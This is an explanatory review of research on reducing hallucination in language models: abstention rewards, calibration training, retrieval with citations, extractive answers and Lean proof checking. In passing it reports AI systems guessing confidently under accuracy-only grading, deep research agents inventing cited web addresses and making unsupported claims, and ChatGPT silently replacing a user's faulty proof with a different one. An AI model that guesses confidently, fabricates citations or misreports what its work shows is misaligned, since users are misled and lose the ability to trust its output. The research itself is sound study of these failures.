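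The company's best published results are for a different product, a coding agent named Aleph. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in formal mathematics, and had scored 100% on Verina, a test of verified code. It said Verina's creators had confirmed the second score. These scores are impressive, but they are not evidence that low energy indicates truth, because in both tests a program checks each proof and rejects any with an invalid step, whatever kind of model wrote it.

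## Training language models to abstain when unsure

A laboratory can also keep the transformer and change what training rewards. This is the main alternative to a new architecture because it can improve existing models. Kalai and colleagues argue in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" that the usual way of grading language models encourages guessing, and that a different scoring rule would make it worthwhile for them to say "I don't know".

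### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40 questions, it scores 60. If it guesses, its expected score is 64, but it will also give about 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right, while an abstention always scores zero.

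"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by accuracy scores, which can lead them to reject a more careful model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA, then added a rule that withheld an answer if two attempts disagreed. Their scores imply that the rule cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and correct answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the original version higher, although it made about three times as many errors.

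### Announcing a confidence target

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is:

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. With a 70% chance, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. Each of the 10% guesses in the earlier example would lose 2.6 points on average.

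Some exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar deductions for wrong answers. Earlier researchers also penalised models for errors, but they rarely told the models about the penalty. A model can't choose well between answering and abstaining unless it knows the confidence threshold, t. If it has a 60% chance of being right, it should answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.75.

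Announcing the target made current models more cautious, but not cautious enough. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more on SimpleQA as the target rose. But at deductions of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

### Using the rule as a reward

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain when unsure. The model answers training questions, a grader scores the answers, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average.

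*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. If a model attempts a question four times, answering wrongly twice and abstaining twice, the average score is −0.5. The abstentions score above average, so they become more likely. If three attempts are correct and one is an abstention, the average is 0.75, so abstention becomes less likely. The reward therefore encourages abstention mainly on questions that the model usually gets wrong. A reward that treats abstentions as errors cannot do this, because when no attempt is correct, all attempts score the same.

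The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with and without documents retrieved by a search. The abstention rates here are what remains after subtracting the correct and wrong answers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents: before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With documents: right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With documents: TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
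| Without documents: before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Without documents: right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Without documents: TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. Without documents, the trained model also gave more false answers than the untrained model. TruthRL cut false answers by more than half both with and without documents.

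TruthRL helped a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, less. On CRAG, it reduced the model's wrong answers from 26.4% to 17.3%, while correct answers fell from 58.5% to 57.9%. GPT-5 gave more wrong answers (24.7%) than the trained Llama model, but also more correct ones (67.0%).

TruthRL also depends heavily on its grader, which is normally a language model that judges whether answers are correct. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a rule-based grader, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right.

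### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Another method trains the model to give a confidence with every answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call theirs RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is:

R = o − (c − o)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is q² − (c − q)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

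Some other scoring rules for probabilities would encourage deliberate errors. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. Under RLCR, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.25 and the deliberate error still scores 0.

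Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on:

| | Base model | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
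| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other datasets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It did not make the model abstain, and 37.9% of its answers were still wrong. Most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward. Merely prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

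### One model for many confidence targets

TruthRL builds in a single confidence threshold for answering, but a chemist choosing a dose needs more certainty than one collecting ideas. A model that could follow a target set by the user would suit both. In an earlier study, Wu and colleagues tried to train such a model, but its error rate hardly changed with the target. He, He and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to a detail of GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*.

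GRPO normally subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts at a question are wrong and half are abstentions. At t = 0.5 the scores are −1 and 0, while at t = 0.9 they are −9 and 0. These two steps turn both pairs into −1 and +1, so the model gets the same training signal for both targets.

He and colleagues removed the division. Penalties at high targets then became large enough to destabilise training, so they multiplied all the scores for a target by (1 − t)^b and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. This reduces the largest penalties without changing when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

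They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from HotpotQA, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points short of the highest target. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, close to the 58.2% of a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

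The team also trained a version with 30 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the pooled questions fell short of the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points across ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The average shortfall was 2.5 points for an RLCR model of the same size, used with a program that withheld answers when the model's stated confidence was below the target.

### Correct answers lost through abstention

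A stricter threshold removes correct answers along with false ones. Wei and colleagues trained separate versions of TruthRL that gave −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points for abstaining. Since a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering has an expected score of 2q − 1, so these rewards correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with documents, the results were:

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
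|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% avoided 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 1.1 correct ones. Raising it again to 75% avoided another 3.6 wrong answers but lost another 6.1 correct ones. The second increase could be worthwhile for drug doses but not for a literature search where someone will check every result.

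Cruder training can lose far more correct answers. R-Tuning, an older method that Wei and colleagues also tested, trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it never gets right. After this training on CRAG, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, although it had solved 83.0% of them before. With TruthRL, it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

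### Unfamiliar topics and confidence as a trained output

RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar datasets as on HotpotQA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that the reward encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, and recommends checking calibration on separate data.

The method of He and colleagues did especially poorly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers fell short of the target by an average of 38.1 percentage points, compared with 38.9 points for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The average target was 45%, so both models were wrong on nearly everything they answered. The new training halved the points lost per question, apparently because the model answered fewer questions, but it hardly helped the model choose which ones to answer.

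A language model also generates a stated confidence, such as "80%", in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing forces the number to agree with its other statements. When Damani et al. sampled several answers to the same question on unfamiliar datasets, the confidences that RLCR gave to mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. He et al. found that their RLCR model stated confidences only in steps of ten percentage points, so a target of 95% cannot be applied precisely.

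### Long answers with a few doubtful claims

All three training experiments used questions with short answers that a grader could mark right or wrong. A scientific report may contain many sound claims and a few doubtful ones, so abstaining from the whole report would waste most of the work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that any response containing a falsehood could count as an error in their theory, but acknowledge that considering degrees of error would be natural.

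Suppose a model could write 20 claims, 18 with a 99% chance of being true and two with a 50% chance, and that errors are independent. A report with all 20 claims has a 21% chance of being free of errors. Without the two doubtful claims, the chance rises to 83%, which is enough to answer at t = 0.75. But the expected score for that report would be 0.34, compared with 0.96 for a report with just one of the safe claims. Grading the whole report at once would therefore teach the model to write as little as possible.

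Grading each claim separately would give the right incentive in this example. On average, each safe claim would earn 0.96 points and each doubtful one would lose a point, so the model should write the 18 safe claims and omit the others. But the grader would have to split every report into claims and check each one, and the model could gain points by adding obvious facts.

A model can be rewarded for abstaining only if it sometimes abstains during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that Jha and colleagues had trouble with exploration in open-ended tasks, meaning that the model did not try a wide enough range of responses.

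### How this differs from a filter

Unlike a filter, TruthRL and the method from He and colleagues change the network's weights, so the model itself becomes less likely to produce a false answer. Both methods need a grader and known answers during training, but the finished model needs neither to decide whether to answer. The lower bound on errors after pretraining does not rule out this reduction in false answers, because rewarding "I don't know" moves the model's output away from the distribution of its training text.

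RLCR lies between the two approaches. Its training changes how the model estimates its confidence, but someone still has to add a rule that withholds answers when confidence is below a chosen level.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a filter, a second model of the same size trained to estimate whether another model's answers were correct. The answering model had been trained on right-or-wrong rewards. RLCR had a lower calibration error than the filter, at 0.03 compared with 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.21 compared with 0.24 on the unfamiliar datasets. The filter did better in a separate experiment on mathematics, where it gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. RLCR matched the filter after a short round of training on worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but RLCR's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets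 fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

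## Storing facts outside the network and citing them

Training a model to abstain can stop it from inventing a fact but cannot supply the missing one. Another approach keeps facts in a store outside the network, where people can read, correct and cite them, and has the model look them up.

One reason to store facts outside the network is that a network has limited room for them. *KARLA* (2026), which describes how to make a language model answer from a database the user already owns, cites an estimate that networks store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 2 gigabytes of facts. The literature-search system OpenScholar draws on roughly 235 million passages of up to 250 words, and the same model could retain only about a quarter of a bit for each word. A network must also be trained on a fact many times to recall it reliably,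 while a store needs only one copy. In Kalai and colleagues' theory, facts that appear once in the training text cause errors. A store can hold these as easily as common facts, though it will still lack any fact that no document contains.

### From a question to a cited answer

The usual way to connect a model to a store is retrieval-augmented generation: a program finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a version for scientific literature, which works as follows:

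1. **Query.** A small network turns the question into a vector, and a language model extracts keywords from it.

2. **Search.** The small network has already turned every passage in the store into a vector, and the program takes the 100 passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. It adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and from a web search limited to academic sites.

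3. **Ranking.** Because the small network processed each passage without seeing the question, some of the 100 merely share its topic. A larger network now reads the question and each passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. The program also gives weight to how often a paper has been cited, keeps at most three passages per paper, and passes on the best five or ten.

4. **Writing.** The language model writes a draft from these passages, with numbers in the text that point to them. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.

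5. **Citations.** The model checks whether the passages support each claim that needs a citation, and adds citations where they are missing.

Each number points to a record the program already holds, so the model never has to recall a title or an author. Search alone does not prevent invented references if the model can still write them freely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 4.8% of the web addresses cited by eight models with search were invented. For two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, the rate was 10.7%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% and Google's 13.3%. The study suggests that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but outsiders cannot check this.

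### The OpenScholar evaluation

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington built OpenScholar. *Nature* accepted the OpenScholar paper in 2026, according to Ai2's announcement, *Now in Nature* (2026). The figures here come from the 2024 preprint. The full store holds 45 million open-access papers, but the tests used an earlier version with papers only up to January 2023.

Asai and colleagues counted references to papers that do not exist. Without retrieval, these made up 78.7% of GPT-4o's references in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. OpenScholar, using a model with 8 billion parameters, produced none in either field.

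They then graded whether the citations supported the text. Recall is the share of statements needing a citation that have adequate support, and precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are needed there. The citation score F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A system with 60% precision and 40% recall scores 48%. The results on questions that require several papers were:

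| | Correctness, computer science | Citation F1, computer science | Citation F1, biomedicine | Citation F1, neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with simple retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| PaperQA2, a rival system | 45.6 | 48.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

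Making sure that a cited paper exists is easier than making sure that it supports the claim. OpenScholar's 8B model had no invented references, but its citation score was only about 50. The score is somewhat too strict because it counts a sentence as unsupported when the citation is in the next sentence. The ranking step mattered most, since removing it lowered the 8B model's citation score in computer science from 47.9 to 28.2, while removing the final citation check lowered it only to 44.0.

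Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers to 108 questions with answers written by other experts, who had spent about an hour on each. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the experts' answers in 70% of comparisons, the 8B version in 51%, and GPT-4o without retrieval in 32%. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', but shortened versions still won or tied 75% of the time in a smaller test.

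These preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. The graders spent about five minutes on each comparison, which leaves little time to open the cited papers. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned how much an answer covered and only 9% mentioned its citations.

### Training a model to look facts up

OpenScholar adds a store of passages to a model that has already memorised many facts, and the model may rely on its memory instead. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) change pretraining so that the model memorises less. They later renamed their design the limited memory language model (LMLM).

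A language model first goes through the training text and marks facts that consist of an entity, a relation and a value. It inserts a lookup before each value, so that a sentence about Napoleon becomes:

Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The facts from all the lookups form the database. Training then uses the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, but leaves out M, the set of tokens that the lookups return:

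L(θ) = −Σ ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), over all t not in M

The model therefore learns when to start a lookup and what to look up, but training does not penalise it for failing to predict the answer inside the parentheses. The date after the parentheses still counts towards the loss, but the model can copy it from a few words earlier. In ordinary training, a model that assigns equal probability to 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, on a birthday, and can reduce it only by memorising the date. With the lookup, copying brings the loss close to zero, so memorising the date reduces it by almost nothing more.

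When the finished model writes an answer, it generates the query and pauses. A program finds the most similar entry in the database and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models on about 3 billion tokens from Wikipedia, which yielded 54.6 million facts. They compared models of the same size on two tests. One measured the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supported, and the other asked the model to complete a statement with a missing fact. For the largest model, with 382 million parameters, the scores were:

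| | Biographies | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| LMLM with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

LLaMA2-7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters, scored 34.0% and 60.5%. The lookups more than doubled the biography score, but about two-thirds of the claims still lacked support. Some errors occur because the matching accepts entries that are only similar to the query. If nothing is similar enough, the program returns "unknown", and the model keeps writing even though it was never trained on this case. An obvious next step would be to combine lookups with a reward for abstention.

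Ordinary retrieval beat LMLM on one of the two tests. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 with four Wikipedia passages in its prompt scored 20.1% on biographies and 75.8% on missing facts, while an LMLM of the same size scored 23.9% and 58.7%. The comparison is only rough because the retrieval version used OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had different training data.

### Deleting and correcting a fact

Engineers can remove a fact from an LMLM by deleting its database entry. With an ordinary model, they have to train it further, which can damage related knowledge.

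Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They removed the entries for 5% of the data, then compared the result with a model that had never trained on that 5%. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two, and the LMLM kept its other abilities. When they used the strongest method that retrains the network, the network lost some general ability.

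Correcting a fact should work the same way, by overwriting the value, but the main experiments tested only deletion. Finding every copy of a fact is difficult in practice because the database has 8.5 million different relation names, almost as many as it has entities (9.5 million), so "birth date" and "date of birth" may well be separate entries. Some facts probably also remain in the weights, since the model scored 38.5% without the database.

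*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the LMLM in which facts no longer have to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. It stores short pieces of text copied from the training documents, each with a link to its source. The model searches with a vector from inside the network instead of a written query. This allows for more kinds of fact, but a person checking an answer can read only the retrieved text, not the search vector. Feldman and colleagues report that a version with 360 million parameters matched GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-Verified and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. A network this small can memorise very little, so the score mainly reflects the contents of the store.

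Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, apply the same masking to web searches. They insert queries and results into ordinary training text and leave the results out of the loss. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model matched or beat a conventionally trained 3.3-billion-parameter model on questions that require factual knowledge. Both models had search results available, and the larger one took roughly five times as much computation to train.

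### Answers made only of quotations

An LMLM learns to copy the value it receives, but nothing forces it to. In a stricter design, the model selects text from sources instead of writing the answer itself. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) answers questions with passages from about 114,000 papers on computational linguistics. It retrieves sections of papers, and a small network then labels each word as relevant or not. The program prints the relevant text exactly as it appears in the source.

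The network can only label words already in the stored text, so the system cannot invent a sentence, number or reference, however badly the network performs. A language model can also select the quotations, but it writes them out, so a program has to check that each one occurs in the source. The guarantee covers only the stored text, which can differ from the printed page. When Recski and colleagues converted PDFs to plain text automatically, the conversion dropped some formulas.

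*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes a slightly freer approach by Schuster and colleagues, in which a model joins short quotations, such as names and dates, with its own words. A program can apply the same idea to a database by inserting a stored number into a gap the model has left in a sentence. The number will match the database, but the sentence may still be wrong. For example, if the database records that 12 patients left a trial, the model could write that 12 patients died.

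### How a cited answer can still be wrong

Suppose a doctor asks whether a hypothetical drug, velarin, lowers blood pressure in people with kidney disease. The system cites only papers from the store, which contains several on velarin.

The search may return the wrong passage. A paper might report that velarin lowered blood pressure by 9 mmHg in a trial that excluded people with kidney disease. This passage contains nearly every word of the question, so it may rank first, and a system limited to quotations would quote it exactly. When Recski and colleagues checked the top five sections retrieved for each of 20 queries, they judged 53 of the 100 irrelevant. Their best network helped by selecting nothing from 60 of the sections, but about 35% of the words it selected were not ones the researchers had marked, and it missed about 55% of the words they had marked. The test is small, a language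 model wrote the queries, and the researchers did the marking themselves.

Even with the right passage, the system may write a sentence that the passage does not support. For example, a trial of velarin in kidney patients might find a 2 mmHg fall in blood pressure that could easily be due to chance, and the system might cite that trial for the claim that velarin "lowers blood pressure in kidney disease". A reference checker would accept the citation because the trial is real.

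This kind of error was common in commercial systems in August 2025, when *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited several deep research agents. Depending on the agent, 31.4% to 79.1% of citations were accurate, and 12.5% to 97.5% of statements lacked support. The agent with the largest share of unsupported statements gave only about one citation for every five statements. Its citation accuracy was therefore still 58.0%, and a reader who checked only its citations would have missed most of the unsupported statements.

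The system built around a model makes a large difference to how accurately it cites sources. On academic survey tasks, *ReportBench* (2025) found that cited statements matched their sources 78.9% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research, compared with 31.4% for o3, the model that powers it. Newer agents may do better.

A source may be false. If a velarin trial reports made-up data, the system can retrieve the right passage, summarise it accurately and cite it correctly, and the doctor will still get a false answer. None of OpenScholar's five steps tests whether a paper is true, and its use of citation counts could favour a false paper that is widely cited. Training a model to rely on its store may increase this risk. Ponkshe and colleagues gave their model evidence that contradicted established facts, and it followed that evidence more often than the conventionally trained model did. They present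 this as an advantage because it lets corrected evidence change the model's answers, but mistaken evidence would change them in the same way.

An outside store does make the repair easier. When a journal retracts the trial, an editor can delete it, and the system will stop citing it without retraining. The editor would also have to find the reviews that repeat its result. Until somebody discovers the fraud, the system would need a way to infer that a source is unreliable, which is one aim of the Scientist AI proposal.

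The answer may also combine sources in a way that none of them supports. One paper might report that velarin lowers blood pressure more at higher concentrations in the blood, and another that people with kidney disease clear the drug half as fast. The system could infer that velarin works better in people with kidney disease and cite both papers. Each citation supports its part of the argument, but no study has tested the conclusion, and kidney disease might make blood vessels respond less to the drug. Experts also supported synthesis statements in the Kosmos reports less often than any other kind.

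A system that only quotes could not write this conclusion. It would print the two findings and leave the doctor to decide whether they can be combined. This avoids the error, but it also prevents the system from producing a correct conclusion that nobody has published.

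## Claims checked by formal proof or by computation

If someone writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, and so can check the conclusion even when no source contains it. For claims about data, the nearest equivalent is a program that computes the conclusion from stated assumptions.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A complete theorem can fit on two lines:

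```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem and states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second line is the proof, which takes a theorem from Lean's library and applies it to a and b. If the second line used Nat.mul_comm instead, Lean would reject it, because that theorem is about multiplication. Lean would also reject a proof that cited a theorem missing from the library, whereas an invented reference in a journal article can get through peer review.

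Longer proofs use tactics, which are commands that build parts of a proof automatically, and Mathlib, a large library of proved results. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) uses both to verify a fast way to multiply large numbers. A tactic may be complicated and contain bugs, but it must produce a proof in Lean's basic language. A small program called the kernel then checks each step of that proof against a few rules of inference, the definitions, and the axioms, which are statements accepted without proof.

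If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, assuming that the axioms don't contradict each other and the kernel has no relevant bug. A reader should also check that the proof does not rely on a convenient added axiom or contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, which exposes both problems.

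The guarantee holds whether a mathematician worked out the proof or a language model guessed it, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. This makes the kernel stricter than most checks on a model's output, which can accept a wrong answer.

### Searching for a proof

A language model and a proof checker can work together in a loop:

1. A person or a model writes the statement in Lean.

2. Lean displays the goal, meaning what remains to be proved.

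3. The model proposes one or more next steps.

4. Lean tries each step. It returns an error if the step is invalid, and otherwise displays the new goals.

5. A search procedure decides which partial proof to extend, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until one has no goals left. The kernel then checks the whole proof.

Some systems propose a whole proof at a time and use the error messages to revise it. In either case, the model can be wrong most of the time. If each attempt at a proof independently has a probability p of being valid, the chance of finding at least one valid proof in k attempts is:

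1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a valid proof, the chance of finding at least one is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. The user never has to see the failed attempts. If the model lacks an idea that the proof needs, its chance of success may be zero however many attempts it makes, but the system will then return no proof instead of a false one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, also used the checker for training. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and reinforcement learning made the steps that led to accepted proofs more likely. The proofs were checked automatically, so no human had to mark them. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful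 practice, because its proof was checked against the formal statement rather than the original problem.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest, after up to three days of computation. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025).

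A year later, *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) described a system from the company Harmonic that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest. The system plans a proof in ordinary language, divides it into smaller results called lemmas, and searches for a Lean proof of each. An experimental OpenAI model also solved five problems that year, but it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to The Decoder, former IMO medallists had to grade them.

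Research papers are harder. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a rival system, gave Aristotle two number theory papers along with the theorems to prove. On one, Aristotle worked for 40 hours and produced 751 lines with two gaps, each marked "sorry". On the other, it worked for 24 hours and produced 24 lines, with "sorry" in place of a proof for the only theorem. LeanMarathon completed both, using 8,513 and 3,988 lines. LeanMarathon's developers chose the test, so the comparison may favor their system. But Aristotle's failures were easy to see, and its report on the first paper described the two missing pieces as the "deepest mathematical content".

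### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel checks a formal statement, but the claim that people care about is usually in ordinary language. Someone has to translate it, and a mistake in the translation can make a correct proof worthless. Suppose a student claims that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. The claim is false, since 1 divided by any number is never zero. But Lean accepts this proof:

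```
theorem odd_claim : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The first line states that there is a real number x for which 1/x = 0. The second supplies x = 0 and uses a tactic called simp to check it. Lean's library defines division by zero as 0, which saves authors from proving that the denominator is not zero every time they divide. Under that definition, 1/0 = 0 and the theorem is true. The proof is valid, but the formal statement does not mean what the student meant. Adding the condition x ≠ 0 would make the statement false and therefore unprovable.

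A translation can also fail by including assumptions that contradict each other. Any claim about all doses that are both above 10 mg and below 5 mg is true, because there are no such doses. A contradiction like this may be hard to notice among a dozen technical conditions.

Translation errors were common in 2025. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems often used to test provers, and found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements in more than half of them. Some of these made the problem easier. When models had to translate a problem and then prove it, the best combination succeeded on about 36%. Published success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof would suggest about 67% if the two were independent. After the team corrected the statements, the best result rose to 70%. *ReForm* (2025),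 which trains a model to check its own translations, reports that even human experts made errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of cases.

Newer models may translate better, but a research result may depend on several pages of definitions, whereas a competition problem takes only a sentence or two to state. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, invites users to report and fix incorrect statements.

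In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, five physicists took charge of the 1,147-page proof and later released its Lean code. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only "weak existence". The official description of the prize problem accepts weak existence only if the solver also proves further properties, which he says OpenAI has not done. His objection would stand even if every line of the code were correct, though he is a harsh critic of the whole project and his is only one reading.

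### A verified theorem beside an unverified paper

Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean proof may not confirm the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked it to write their argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted.

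They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the million-dollar problems, by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, which is a stronger assumption, so the Lean code does not confirm the paper's lemma. For another estimate, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the method of proof.

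This does not show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim either way. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who needs only the final theorem can therefore rely on the Lean version, if its statement is right, but one who wants to use a lemma from the paper has to check that lemma separately.

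Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. Like the theorem that hallucination is inevitable, this result concerns all possible inputs. It rules out a perfect translator but can't be used to estimate how often a good one would fail on ordinary papers.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

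On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, nearly all written by a model it had not released. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

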